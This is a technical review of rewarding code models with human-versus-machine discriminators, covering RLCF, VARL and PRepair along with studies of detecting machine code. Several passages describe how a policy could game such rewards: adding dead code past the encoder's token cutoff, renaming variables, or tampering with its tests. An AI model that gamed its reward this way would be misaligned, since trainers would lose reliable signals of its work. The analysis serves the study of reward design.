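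The objective does have an odd consequence. Take two programs $a$ and $b$, and let $\rho$ and $\pi$ again be the probabilities that a person and the policy write each one. Their combined contribution to the average that training minimizes is

$$\bigl(\pi(a)\rho(b) - \pi(b)\rho(a)\bigr)\tanh\bigl(s(a) - s(b)\bigr).$$

The discriminator lowers its loss by giving a higher score to whichever program has the larger ratio $\rho/\pi$ and by continuing to widen the gap. Trained to the limit, it would rank programs by the same ratio as the standard discriminator, but its comparisons would all approach −1 or +1. In the three-style example, small edits would earn 0.20 on average against a human reference, medium edits −0.75 and rewrites −0.95. Medium edits would score nearly as low as rewrites, whereas the standard discriminator gave medium edits 0.43 and rewrites 0.08. Jain and colleagues trained their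 discriminator for five epochs before reinforcement learning, so it presumably stopped well short of this limit.

One example from Jain and colleagues suggests that the scores can still get extreme. The task was to check whether three lengths form a right triangle. A generated program read the lengths one at a time, where the reference used a loop, and swapped the two sides of the Pythagorean equation. It scored about +1. The paper presents this as the discriminator rewarding an equivalent solution equally, but under its formula, equally good programs should score 0. A score of +1 means the network rated the generated program far above the reference. A second program, full of nested comparisons that made no sense, compiled and scored below 0.

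RLCF also differs from VARL in what its encoder is meant to preserve. Before building the discriminator, Jain and colleagues trained CodeBERT further with a triplet loss. For each anchor program, the loss pulled the vector of another solution to the same problem closer and pushed the vector of a program for a different problem away. The researchers hoped the discriminator would reward programs that work like the reference without copying it.

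This loss suits RLCF, whose discriminator has to substitute for missing tests, but it works against a reward meant to capture style. The one-line repair and the rewrite of `moving_average` solve the same problem, so the loss would pull their vectors together. Later training to recognize the reference also updates CodeBERT's weights, so it could separate the vectors again, but it would have to undo part of the earlier training.

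### A language model as the discriminator

Damani and colleagues did not use a separate code encoder. For bug fixing, both the policy and the discriminator started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model more than 50 times the size of CodeBERT. Unlike RLCF's discriminator, their discriminator scores one candidate at a time, without a reference solution.

The encoder takes as input the problem statement, the buggy program and the candidate fix. It needs the buggy program if the reward is to favour small edits, because a classifier given only the finished function couldn't distinguish a one-line change from a complete rewrite. The input excludes the policy's written reasoning because the human demonstrations have none, so its presence alone would identify every policy output.

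The training recipe combines the 20-step warm-up, balanced batches, the filter for passing candidates, replay buffers that keep the policy's earlier outputs in the training data, and the 80% accuracy limit on updates. To balance the batches, Damani and colleagues pair each human fix with one of the policy's eight candidates, chosen at random, because otherwise policy outputs would outnumber human ones eight to one.

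Jain and colleagues found some support for the warm-up. Their policies did better when the discriminator had trained on policy outputs before reinforcement learning began than when it started from scratch.

Balanced batches affect the gap between rewards as well as their average. In the three-style example, at a ratio of eight to one, the best possible discriminator would give small edits 0.33 and rewrites 0.01, shrinking the gap between them from 0.72 to 0.32. Some versions of GRPO would correct for this by dividing by the spread of rewards within each group. Damani and colleagues removed that step, so a smaller gap would mean a weaker push towards small edits.

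Keeping only the policy's passing candidates could give the discriminator a new shortcut. If the policy's examples came only from problems it could solve, while the human examples came from all problems, the discriminator could learn to associate hard problems with human authors. A simplified version of the algorithm avoids this by also leaving out the human fix whenever the policy's candidate for that prompt failed. Both labels then cover the same problems, but the discriminator gets no human fixes for the bugs that are hardest for the policy.

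The accuracy limit matters mostly early in training. In the three-style example, the best discriminator labels small edits as human and everything else as the policy's, and is right exactly 80% of the time. Once the policy's code is closer to human code than in that example, no discriminator can stay above the limit, so updates continue uninterrupted. The limit pauses training only when human and policy code are easier to tell apart than in the example, which is quite likely with whole programs.

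### Training the encoder or only the classifier

Freezing a discriminator can mean freezing only the encoder while still training the small classifier on top, or freezing the whole discriminator while the policy trains. RLCF's version with a fixed discriminator froze the whole thing. Its CodeBERT had already gone through both triplet training and discriminator training, so its weights differed from those Feng and colleagues released.

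Freezing the encoder saves computation, because the trainer can compute each human program's vector once and reuse it. But the classifier can then use only distinctions that the vector already makes easy to find, and evidence from ordinary text suggests that this lowers accuracy. *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models* (2021) reports significantly lower scores on three tasks when only the classifier on top of BERT, a text encoder, could learn. The drop also depended on which layer supplied the vector, and the second layer worked best on one sentiment task.

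Fine-tuning the encoder lets it adapt to the difference between human code and the policy's code, but it may lose other information. In *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code*, Troshin and Chirkova (2022) compared versions of PLBART, another pretrained code model, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on translation between programming languages preserved almost everything they tested for. Fine-tuning to classify programs as duplicates or as defective lost the most, and they suspect that those classifiers learned to rely on superficial cues.

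Shi, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*, reached the more optimistic conclusion that fine-tuning preserved most properties of the code and mainly changed the top two layers. Both results can be true, since the lower layers may keep information that the final vector loses. But a discriminator usually takes its vector from the last layer, where losing information would do the most harm. Shi and colleagues propose freezing the lower layers and training the rest, which saves computation and might be a reasonable compromise for a discriminator too.

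### What the vector keeps and loses

Researchers use probes to find out what an embedding contains. As *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (2022) explains, if a simple classifier can solve a task from the embedding alone, the embedding must already hold the relevant information. Troshin and Chirkova tested several code models on eight such tasks, keeping the models' weights fixed.

The encoders captured a good deal of information about code structure. A linear probe on CodeT5's embeddings had an error rate of 1.4% when deciding whether a variable was in scope, and 4.6% when deciding whether a variable had been swapped for the wrong one. Predicting data flow between two tokens was harder, with an error rate of 16%. GraphCodeBERT did best on that task, as its training objective would suggest.

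The encoders did less well at capturing behaviour. One task was to separate accepted from wrong submissions among 934 programs for a single contest problem, which usually looked very similar. The error rate with CodeT5 was 23%, close to that of a baseline that only counted tokens. This is a good argument for gating the reward with a verifier, because a vector that barely separates correct from incorrect programs can't replace the tests. The readability result is more troubling, because readability is one of the qualities trainers hope a discriminator will capture. The probe erred 25% of the time on functions that developers had rated, and again the encoders barely beat token counts. A text model with no special training on code did about as well. That dataset had only 200 functions, so a modest advantage could have gone unnoticed.

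The structural probes provide little evidence about layout, because Troshin and Chirkova removed the comments and line breaks from the functions in the first six tasks. A discriminator can respond to indentation or blank lines only if its tokenizer preserves them, since anything removed before encoding can't affect the score. Punctuation within a line clearly matters, since hiding brackets, colons and operators from PLBART damaged its performance on almost every task. Hiding keywords such as `for` made little difference.

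Evidence on how much code models rely on identifier names is mixed. Replacing names with `var1` and `var2` had little effect on most of the probes. In code search, however, *CLARC* (2026) found that anonymizing names sharply reduced performance, and fine-tuning did not close the gap. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports that current language models also give names too much weight, which suggests that VARL's larger discriminator is vulnerable too. By contrast, *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* (2023) concludes from experiments with renamed variables that models do learn some of the meaning of code, at least in a restricted setting.

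The most likely explanation is that an embedding can contain structural information that a classifier on top of it doesn't use. Discriminator training rewards any feature that separates human-written code from generated code, and names are often the easiest one.

A human-likeness reward should be somewhat sensitive to names, because choosing clear names is part of writing code well. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) reviews tests that rename variables or alter comments and check whether a model's answer stays the same. A human-likeness reward should fail some of these tests, but the effect of renaming shouldn't be too large. If renaming `averages` to `out` raised the score of the rewritten `moving_average` from 0.2 to 0.7, the policy would learn to rename variables and keep rewriting functions.

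Text beyond the encoder's input limit has no effect on the score. CodeBERT accepts 512 tokens, and Troshin and Chirkova cut longer programs at that point. RLCF allowed up to 500 tokens for the prompt and 384 for the response when training the policy. The policies' tokenizers differ somewhat from CodeBERT's, but the longest pairs would still exceed its limit. If the tokenizer keeps the beginning of the input, a long task description pushes the end of the program past the limit. The policy could then add dead code or a second copy of the function after the cutoff without changing its score.

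## What classifiers pick up when they separate human from machine code

Classifiers can tell human code from machine code almost perfectly when the test programs resemble the ones they trained on. But many of the differences they use have little to do with quality, and their accuracy often falls sharply on a new kind of software. The evidence comes from studies in which researchers collect programs by people and by language models, train a classifier on some of them and test it on the rest, without using its scores to train a language model.

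Most of these researchers wanted to catch undeclared machine code rather than improve it. *SemEval-2026 Task 13*, ACL's public competition in detecting machine-generated code, cites academic integrity, hiring and software security as its reasons.

### Near-perfect scores on familiar programs

Early classifiers learned to recognise a single generator. *Is this Snippet Written by ChatGPT?* (2023) introduced GPTSniffer, a CodeBERT classifier trained on code from GitHub and ChatGPT. *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024) introduced CodeGPTSensor, which fine-tuned UniXcoder to give functions similar vectors when they had the same kind of author, human or machine, and dissimilar vectors otherwise. This objective suits a human-likeness reward better than RLCF's triplet loss, which grouped programs by problem.

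Later datasets are more varied. For *CoDet-M4*, Orel, Azizov and Nakov (2025) collected about 500,000 Python, Java and C++ programs written by people and by five language models. They removed all comments and fine-tuned several encoders to tell human code from machine code. Like most studies of this kind, theirs reports macro-F1, which measures how well a classifier finds the members of each class while avoiding false alarms, and gives both classes equal weight. On a scale of 0 to 100, UniXcoder scored 98.7 on held-out programs and CodeBERT scored 95.7.

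The mix of sources made the classification task easier than it looks. In the test set, 92% of the programs from LeetCode and similar sites are machine-written, compared with 22% of those from Codeforces and 29% of those from GitHub. A classifier that identified only the source and guessed the more common author for that source would be right 80% of the time. UniXcoder must have learned more than the source, since it scored at least 96.5 within each one. CodeBERT may have relied on the source more, because it scored only 87.6 on the LeetCode group.

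Orel, Paul and colleagues later built DroidCollection (*Droid*, 2025), a dataset with 1.06 million programs, 43 generators and seven languages that covers algorithmic problems, general software and research code. Their best classifier, DroidDetect, uses the ModernBERT encoder and scored above 99. They also retested GPTSniffer. The released version averaged 41 across the three kinds of code, and a version fine-tuned on DroidCollection averaged 92. GPTSniffer's encoder was capable of the task, but its original training data, about 7,400 programs, was too narrow.

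### Which features carry the difference

Layout is a strong clue to whether a person or a machine wrote a program. The detector in *Between Lines of Code* (2024) compares a program with copies whose spaces and line breaks it has altered. In CoDet-M4, a classifier that used only simple measurements of the code scored 88.8. According to an analysis of its decisions, language models separate parts of a program with blank lines more often than people do. They also use more assignments, and their code has slightly shallower syntax trees.

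Length is a less consistent clue. Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, found that machine-written programs in the competition's training data averaged 1,053 characters, compared with 600 for human-written ones, but that the human programs were longer in C++ and Java. More than 90% of the data is Python, so a classifier could do well overall by treating long programs as machine-written. If the same classifier were used as a reward for Java, it would push the policy toward programs shorter than those humans write.

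Comments seem to transfer better. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, tried about 30 features and kept only the share of lines that are comments and the share of verbs among the words in those comments. A decision tree two levels deep scored 65.6 on the test set using these features. Adding a count of the branches in each function made no difference to a similar classifier.

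Other clues come from how researchers collected the code. Yotkova and colleagues noticed about 5,000 training programs that began with a line containing only the name of a language, such as `python`. They think this line is left over from the formatting of chat replies. Some machine-written programs also broke off before the end. A maintainer would never see the stray language name in a finished patch, and a verifier would reject most of the incomplete programs.

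Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) report that variable names matter too in *AICD Bench*, a benchmark of two million programs from 77 generators in nine languages. The evidence on error handling is thinner, because it appeared in their analysis only when classifiers had to recognise hybrids, which are programs that a person wrote and a model completed or rewrote. Explicit `try` and `except` blocks counted against the hybrid label.

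Maintainers care about names, comments and needless branches much more than blank lines. But even the features that matter to them measure only quantity, so the share of comment lines is the same whether or not the comments help anyone. Whether more comments suggest a human or a machine may also differ between classifiers. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, describe a short human-written function that their classifier labelled as machine-written, and they attribute the error to the function's brevity and lack of comments. The classifier also labelled a heavily commented GPT-4 program as human-written. Both errors run opposite to the pattern that Yotkova and colleagues used, although two chosen examples are weak evidence.

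Chauhan and Nur also cut every program to 64 tokens, and the score on familiar data fell only from 99.3 to 94.6. They take the drop as a sign that short excerpts aren't enough. For a reward, the small size of the drop seems more important, because a classifier that needs so few tokens can't be judging the design of a whole program.

Code that looks more human isn't always better, as one result from AICD Bench shows. When a classifier had to identify the model family behind each program, it mistook 48% of the programs by StarCoder, an older family of code models, for human ones. It did so for only 0.6% of the programs by GPT-4o and its smaller version, which are much better at programming. Orel and colleagues suggest that StarCoder's code looks human because the models were trained mostly on open-source human code. A reward based on this classifier would often have given StarCoder's programs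 higher scores than those of the better models.

### What the human label contains

Some code labelled human is probably machine-written. For DroidCollection, Orel and colleagues did not exclude code published after coding assistants became popular. To reduce the effect of mislabelled programs, they trained a classifier, removed the 7% of programs labelled human about which it was least certain, and trained again. The score rose by only 0.03 points for separating human from machine programs, and by up to 1.2 points on a harder four-class task that added hybrids and programs from models made to imitate people.

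The researchers chose the 7% cut-off, so it doesn't estimate how much machine-written code got in. Some of the discarded programs may have been unusual human ones. Removing those helps a detector, but a discriminator trained on what remains would accept a narrower range of human styles.

CoDet-M4 takes its Python and Java code from GitHub from a dataset released in 2019, before AI code generation was common. This keeps machine code out of the human samples but makes them older than the machine samples. A classifier could learn to recognise outdated libraries, and a policy trained on its score might use them.

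Suppose that, in the three-style example from the theory section, a fifth of the programs labelled human came from a model with the same mix of styles as the policy. The programs labelled human would then be 68% small edits, 16% medium edits and 16% rewrites. The best discriminator would score small edits at 0.77 instead of 0.80, and rewrites at 0.21 instead of 0.08. The reward would still favour small edits, but less strongly, and a policy that exactly matched the programs labelled human would produce three times as many rewrites as people do.

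Human-written code can also be bad, and the maintainers in METR's review rejected about a third of the human patches they saw. The filters for DroidCollection check that a program parses, has a reasonable length and has English documentation, but not whether it works or is secure. Pasting user input directly into database queries, for example, is a well-known security hole that ordinary tests rarely catch. If people did this in 10% of programs and the policy did it in 1%, the best discriminator would give the insecure version a score of 0.91.

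In CoDet-M4, the human solutions from LeetCode and Codeforces had all passed the sites' tests, while the machine solutions only had to be relevant and extractable. A classifier trained on these labels might partly learn to detect bugs, which would make it look like a better judge of quality than it could be with ordinary human code. VARL instead applies its correctness filter to the policy's programs.

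### Accuracy on unfamiliar programs

The SemEval competition tested how well detectors generalise. Its 500,000 training programs solve algorithmic problems in three languages. The test set adds five more languages, as well as research and production code. Yotkova and colleagues fed vectors from GraphCodeBERT to a simple classifier, which is among the least computationally demanding ways to build a discriminator. It scored 98.2 on programs like those it was trained on and 25.1 on a sample of 1,000 test programs, far worse than guessing.

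Better training reduced the drop in score but didn't eliminate it. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, balanced the programming languages in their training data and trained a language model gently, for a single pass. Their score still fell from 99.6 to 78.9. Chauhan and Nur report a smaller fall, to 84.5, but the accuracy they give for the same test is inconsistent with their other figures.

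| Study | Classifier | Familiar programs | Unfamiliar programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orel and colleagues, CoDet-M4 | UniXcoder | 98.7 | 89.0 (new languages), 55.0 (new domains) |
| Orel and colleagues, CoDet-M4 | CodeBERT | 95.7 | 58.8 (new languages), 43.2 (new domains) |
| Orel and colleagues, Droid | ModernBERT, trained only on algorithmic code | 98.3 | 60.8 (research code), 49.6 (general software) |
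| Yotkova and colleagues | GraphCodeBERT vectors | 98.2 | 25.1 |
| Berdichevsky and colleagues | Language model | 99.6 | 78.9 |

The Droid scores weight each class by its size, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. The datasets also share some sources, so these results aren't fully independent.

Yotkova and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the new languages, but the other studies suggest that the kind of software matters more. In AICD Bench, detectors trained on algorithmic code averaged 63 on algorithmic code in familiar languages, 42 on algorithmic code in new languages, and 20 on new kinds of software in familiar languages.

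A score of 20 suggests that the detectors gave almost every program the same label. The benchmark's scores for trivial guessing imply that about 78% of the test programs belong to one class. Six of the simpler classifiers scored exactly what always choosing the rarer class would give. That class must be "machine", because every model mislabeled some of the human programs and at least one model correctly labeled each machine program. The neural classifiers did only slightly better. They associated the standard opening lines of contest solutions, such as `#include` and `class Solution`, with human authors, while explanatory text often led them to label code as machine-written. Used as rewards, they would probably have trained a policy to make production software look like contest solutions.

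Some of this is avoidable. Ispas and Nisioi scored 73.7 in the competition with CodeBERT, while a baseline with the same encoder scored 30.5. They balanced the languages, removed traces of chat formatting and standardised the whitespace. During training they also randomly deleted comments, import lines and literal values so that the classifier couldn't depend on them. They did not test each measure separately, so it's unclear which ones helped. All of them could be used in a discriminator's feature map or training.

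Large language models without special training gave mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to reason before answering, scored 62.3 on a sample from AICD Bench, higher than any of the trained classifiers. But in the tests by Berdichevsky and colleagues, Qwen3-32B missed 76% of the machine-written programs.

Programs that mix human and machine code are a particular problem for bug fixing, because most of a repaired program is usually the original human code. For CoDet-M4, Orel and colleagues asked models to fill gaps in human programs or rewrite them, and counted the results as machine-written. The UniXcoder classifier recognised only 65% of these hybrids, and its accuracy fell as the share of human code grew. After training with hybrids as a third class, it scored 86 on separating human, machine and hybrid code. A discriminator for repairs therefore needs examples of repaired programs in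 its training data.

### Why unfamiliar programs matter more for a reward

A discriminator used as a reward has to classify code from a new generator after every policy update, whereas an ordinary detector may go months before it has to. Each update changes the policy, so its code no longer quite resembles the code the discriminator learned to recognise. CoDet-M4 includes a small test on new generators, using 126 programs mostly from models absent from its training data. UniXcoder recognised 87% of them as machine-written, and CodeBERT, the encoder in RLCF's discriminator, recognised 50%.

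An error rate of 13% might be acceptable in a detector, but reinforcement learning amplifies the errors. Suppose a discriminator mistakes 13% of the policy's programs for human-written code, and its errors are independent. About two-thirds of groups of eight candidates would then contain at least one misjudged program. That program would receive one of the highest rewards in its group, and the update would make similar programs more likely.

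These studies also did not test the comparison that training uses. F1 measures how well a classifier separates human programs from machine programs, but GRPO compares the policy's candidates with each other, and all of them are machine-written. The reward has to score the more human-like of two machine programs higher. A classifier with a perfect F1 could still fail at this, for example by ranking the candidates by their number of blank lines.

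F1 might exaggerate the damage because it depends on the cut-off between the two labels, and a reward has no cut-off. If a new kind of software raised every score by the same amount, F1 could collapse while the ranking stayed the same. Chauhan and Nur also report the probability that the classifier ranks a random human program and a random machine program correctly, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. This probability fell from 0.999 on familiar programs to 0.851 on the test set, so the ranking also got worse.

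Co-training should help with new generators. VARL also takes its human and policy repairs from the same set of contest problems, so the discriminator can't separate them by the kind of software. The discriminator would still need new human examples before it could score production code.

DroidCollection comes closest to testing a generator that moves towards human style. It includes programs from models that Orel and colleagues prompted or fine-tuned to write more like people. The retrained GPTSniffer correctly labelled 97% of human programs but only 55% of these imitations. DroidDetect, which had such imitations in its training data, correctly labelled 92% of them. Fine-tuning had therefore left differences that a classifier could detect after training on examples. But the imitating models had finished training before DroidDetect existed, so none had been trained with its score as a reward.

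## Training runs that pair a discriminator with a correctness check

RLCF and VARL are the two main experiments that have trained a code model on a discriminator's score, and both combine the score with an automatic check. RLCF used its discriminator to make up for missing tests, and its models solved more problems after training. VARL had tests and used its discriminator for style, and its bug fixes became about as small as human ones. Programmers were not asked in either experiment whether the code looked more human.

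### A discriminator in place of tests

In 2023, Jain and colleagues wanted to apply reinforcement learning to large existing collections of code, most of which lack unit tests. A compiler can check any program, but a policy can pass this check with code unrelated to the task. They added the discriminator to keep the policy on the task.

The training data consisted of 75,000 Java programs that solve about 250 problems. For each example, the training procedure picked a method at random, gave the policy the code up to that point and had it write the rest of the method. If the result didn't compile, the procedure cut it off at the first error and assigned a reward of −1 there. For instance, if a program called `append` on an object that has no such method, the penalty applied to that call and not to the code after it. Additional checks penalised unused variables. Programs that compiled went to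 the discriminator, which compared them with the original method.

After this stage, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned each model on part of MBJP, a set of 966 short Java exercises with three tests each, and evaluated it on the rest. They report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k generated programs passes every test. CodeT5, with 770 million parameters, rose from 4.17% to 6.32% in pass@1 and from 9.27% to 16.49% in pass@100. The percentages fit a test set of 194 problems, which would mean that CodeT5 went from solving 18 problems to 32 with a hundred attempts at each. The pass@100 gains were smaller for CodeGen, which rose from 11.34% to 13.40%, and GPT-2, which rose from 7.21% to 10.82%.

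Part of this improvement came from training the models on a lot of extra Java, not from the discriminator. Jain and colleagues ran several comparisons to separate the causes.

| Extra training before MBJP | CodeT5 pass@1 | CodeT5 pass@100 | CodeGen pass@1 | CodeGen pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17 | 9.27 | 4.54 | 11.34 |
| Supervised, Java programs only | 4.68 | 11.85 | 5.20 | 11.34 |
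| Supervised, with compiler feedback | 5.93 | 12.88 | 5.03 | 12.88 |
| Reinforcement learning, compiler only | 4.15 | 12.88 | 3.62 | 9.28 |
| RLCF, frozen discriminator | 6.60 | 16.49 | 5.04 | 13.91 |
| RLCF, co-trained discriminator | 6.32 | 16.49 | 5.08 | 13.40 |

For CodeT5, supervised training on Java accounts for five of the 14 additional problems solved. Reinforcement learning with only the compiler solved 25 problems, seven fewer than RLCF. This difference is only a rough estimate of the discriminator's contribution, because the compiler-only run also used a different learning algorithm and didn't check for unused variables. For CodeGen, the gap was eight problems. On a single attempt, however, CodeGen did slightly better after supervised training on Java than after RLCF.

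With a hundred attempts, CodeT5 produced a compiling program for 91% of the problems before RLCF and 93% afterwards, while the number of solved problems rose by more than three quarters, so the gains don't come only from programs compiling more often. Jain and colleagues think the discriminator made the models' output depend more on the prompt. This is plausible because a discriminator can easily distinguish a program unrelated to the prompt from the reference.

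Even after RLCF, CodeT5 failed about 94% of the problems on its first attempt, so it's hard to extrapolate to models that usually write working code. Jain and colleagues measured only whether programs compiled, ran and passed tests, and whether static checks found errors or bad practices, so it's unknown whether RLCF made code more human in any other way.

### Frozen and co-trained discriminators in RLCF

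Freezing the discriminator made almost no difference in RLCF, although the theory predicts that the policy can exploit a frozen discriminator by exaggerating whatever it scores highly. CodeT5 reached 6.60% in pass@1 with the frozen discriminator and 6.32% with the co-trained one, a gap of about half a problem on this test set. In pass@100, CodeT5 did equally well with both, and CodeGen solved one more problem with the frozen one.

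On a second benchmark, 942 MathQA test problems that require simple arithmetic but careful reading, both models scored about one percentage point higher in pass@1 with a co-trained discriminator than with a frozen one. CodeGen with a frozen discriminator scored 17.78%, slightly below its 18.21% without RLCF. Jain and colleagues consider these differences insignificant and treat co-trained and frozen discriminators as equivalent.

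They offer two explanations. The KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point, so the discriminator's original training data may still have represented what the policy wrote. Adversarial training is also hard to get right, and its instability may have cancelled out any advantage of an up-to-date discriminator.

Their settings suggest two further reasons. During reinforcement learning, the discriminator's learning rate was one twentieth of what it was in initial training, so the "co-trained" discriminator may not have changed much. Each policy then went through 20 epochs of supervised fine-tuning on MBJP before the evaluation, which could have erased small differences between the two versions.

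The result is therefore weak evidence that freezing the discriminator is safe, because a KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point and the evaluation used tests that the policy could not have exploited. Damani and colleagues used no KL penalty in VARL's bug-fixing experiment, so the policy could move much further. They did not report a run with a frozen discriminator, which would have shown whether co-training matters in that experiment.

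### VARL on bug fixing

For VARL, Damani and colleagues took Python bugs from RunBugRun, a collection of programming-contest submissions. They used 22,000 examples for training and 500 for evaluation, with no contest problem appearing in both sets. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy and prompted it to correct the buggy code and "not rewrite everything from scratch".

The researchers compared VARL with supervised fine-tuning on the human fixes and with two other kinds of reinforcement learning. Test-only training rewarded the model only for passing the tests, and discriminator-only training rewarded it with the discriminator's score whether or not the program worked. Besides accuracy, they measured the token edit distance between each fix and the buggy program.

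| Training | Accuracy | Size of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | little improvement | small |
| Test-only | among the two highest | very large |
| Discriminator-only | no improvement | small |
| VARL | from 50% to 65% | close to human fixes |

The improvement in VARL's accuracy is too large to be chance. It is less certain that VARL matches test-only training, because each accuracy measured on 500 bugs has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a real gap of three or four points could easily go unnoticed.

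Test-only training made the policy rewrite programs despite the instruction in its prompt, because following that instruction earned no extra reward. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed the same drift on other data. When they rewarded only correctness, accuracy rose during training, but edits also grew until changed lines exceeded 60% of the original program's length. The rewriting is therefore unlikely to be specific to one dataset.

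Instructions work better on models that aren't undergoing this kind of training. When Zhu and colleagues prompted current frontier models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess over the minimal edit fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. A trainer who only wants somewhat smaller edits from an existing model should probably try prompting first.

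In one published example, a contestant's program had two mistakes. It stored the result of Python's `.sort()`, which is always `None`, and it used `^` for powers, which is a bitwise operator in Python. The supervised model corrected the powers but left the sorting bug. The test-only model replaced the contestant's method with a different one, which was also wrong. The VARL-trained model moved the sort to its own line, replaced `^` with `**` in both places and kept the rest of the method.

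Gating the discriminator's score by multiplying it by the test result made little difference on bug fixing. Damani and colleagues also tried adding the two, and the policy ended up with similar accuracy and edit sizes. Multiplication made a large difference only on Countdown-Code, a task in which the model can tamper with its tests. The bug-fixing results therefore provide little evidence for the theoretical argument for the gate, though that argument may still be right.

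### Why the discriminator alone did not improve accuracy

In theory, a discriminator could have taught the policy to write correct fixes. If all the human fixes pass their tests, no failing program is labeled human, so the best possible discriminator scores every failing program 0. Damani and colleagues similarly argue that if correctness were easy to learn from the demonstrations, the discriminator would have acted as a verifier and accuracy would have risen.

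Learning this could make the discriminator much more accurate. In the discriminator-only run, its training data included the policy's failing programs, which VARL filters out. The policy started with an accuracy of about 50%, so a discriminator that relied only on whether each program worked could have labelled 75% of a balanced batch correctly, made up of all the human fixes and the failing half of the policy's.

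The discriminator probably learned to judge edit size rather than correctness. A network can estimate edit size by comparing a program with the buggy version, but to judge correctness it has to work out what the program does. The earlier probing results support this explanation, since code encoders were barely better than token counts at separating accepted from rejected contest submissions. Once the policy made small edits, correctness would have been one of the few remaining clues, but training lasted only about 170 steps (one pass over 22,000 examples at 128 per step). A longer run might have turned out differently.

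All of VARL's gain in accuracy therefore depended on the tests. If a trainer used the same discriminator for code without tests, the model would probably write patches that look like human fixes but don't fix the bug. Such patches could be worse than obvious rewrites, because a reviewer may check a small, familiar-looking change less carefully.

RLCF seems to contradict this, as its discriminator apparently helped models solve more problems without any tests. The difference may lie in the kind of mistake the models made. RLCF's small models often wrote programs that had little to do with the task, and a discriminator can detect that without analyzing the details. In bug fixing, every candidate starts from a program that is nearly right, and a correct fix may differ from an incorrect one only in having `<=` instead of `<`. Jain and colleagues also trained their encoder beforehand to give similar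 vectors to solutions to the same problem, while VARL's discriminator had no such training.

### Whether the fixes became more human

The evidence that VARL made code more human consists of edit distances and a few examples. Small edits are part of what reviewers want. Zhu and colleagues asked three developers with five to ten years of experience to compare 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing where they came from. In the cases they could decide, the majority chose the patch with the smaller excess edit as easier to review 94.8% of the time, and as more faithful to the original program 96.9% of the time. Edit distance is thus a good proxy for how easy a repair is to review, at least when the bug is small. Half of the bugs in that study needed only a single token changed.

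A patch can be easy to review without looking human-written. Classifiers distinguish human from machine code partly by blank lines, comments and variable names, but Damani and colleagues report no measurements of these. In the same paper's story-writing experiment, however, they had GPT-5.5 label each story for 15 features, such as tone, pacing and the amount of dialogue, and compared the results with human stories. The same could be done for code with less computation, because a short script can count comments and blank lines.

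Some machine habits may have survived in their example. VARL's fix spreads the contestant's final `print` statement over four lines and adds spaces around operators, though neither change is related to the bug. The supervised model made the same changes. A reviewer would have to check these lines in the diff. Damani and colleagues don't show the human fix, so it's possible, though unlikely, that the contestant reformatted the code too.

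Even for edit size, the policy's fixes may match human fixes less closely than the result suggests, because Damani and colleagues compared the overall distributions of edit distances. Suppose people fix half the bugs by changing two tokens and the other half by changing 40. A policy that changed 40 tokens for each bug in the first half and two for each bug in the second would match the human distribution perfectly but have the wrong edit size for every bug. Measuring the distance between each fix and the human fix for the same bug would reveal this. Their conference abstract describes the measure as distance "to human fixes", but the full paper defines it as distance to the buggy program.

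The demonstrations also limit what the discriminator can learn about human-written code. Contestants write for an automatic judge and may never look at the program again, so their fixes needn't have helpful names or comments. A discriminator trained on these fixes can teach a policy to leave most of the program alone, but not to follow the conventions of a large project, where a good fix might include a new test or an explanation of why the old behaviour was wrong.

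A blind comparison by programmers would help most. They could see VARL's fix and a test-only fix for the same bug, both passing, and choose which they would rather merge. VARL would probably win, given the developers' preference for small edits. It would be more informative to pair each VARL fix with an equally small fix from another method, because size could not then explain any preference.

### Rewarding small edits directly

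VARL's discriminator may have learned mostly to prefer small edits, in which case a trainer could reward small edits directly. Damani and colleagues' explanation for the additive reward's good performance gives this some support. They say that edits close to the original program are more likely to resemble human fixes, so the discriminator's score acts as a smooth signal for edit size.

Ke and colleagues tested the direct approach with PRepair, a system that needs no human fixes. The model first inserts bugs into correct programs, which produced 10,242 buggy programs in Python and 11,200 in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. It then learns to repair them, and its reward depends on passing the tests and on edit cost, the number of changed lines divided by the length of the buggy program.

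The one-line repair of `moving_average` changes one of five lines, so its edit cost is 0.2. The rewrite replaces four lines and adds seven, so its edit cost is 2.2. Suppose a group of eight candidates contains four of each and all pass. The average edit cost is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the standardized edit costs are -1 for the repairs and 1 for the rewrites. PRepair passes these values through the logistic function, which gives penalties of 0.27 and 0.73, and multiplies them by a small coefficient. With the coefficient of 0.05 that Ke and colleagues used for Python, the reward is 0.987 for a repair and 0.963 for a rewrite.

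A failing program earns 0, and the penalty applies only when at least 80% of the group passes, so only correctness counts on bugs that the model still finds hard. PRepair's reward protects correctness better than VARL's gate. In the theory section's example, the gate could favour small edits that passed half the time over rewrites that always passed. Under PRepair's reward, a passing rewrite earns at least 0.95, so rewrites that always pass earn more on average than small edits that fail half the time.

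Ke and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and compared the edit penalty with a reward based only on passing tests. They report the share of fixes that pass and the share that pass while changing no more lines than the reference fix.

| Model and language | Measure (%) | Before training | Tests only | Tests and edit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Python | Pass | 86.3 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
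| | Pass with minimal edit | 60.7 | 47.4 | 81.6 |
| 7B, Verilog | Pass | 57.4 | 68.4 | 68.7 |
| | Pass with minimal edit | 36.7 | 8.5 | 68.1 |
| 3B, Python | Pass | 53.8 | 80.5 | 79.1 |
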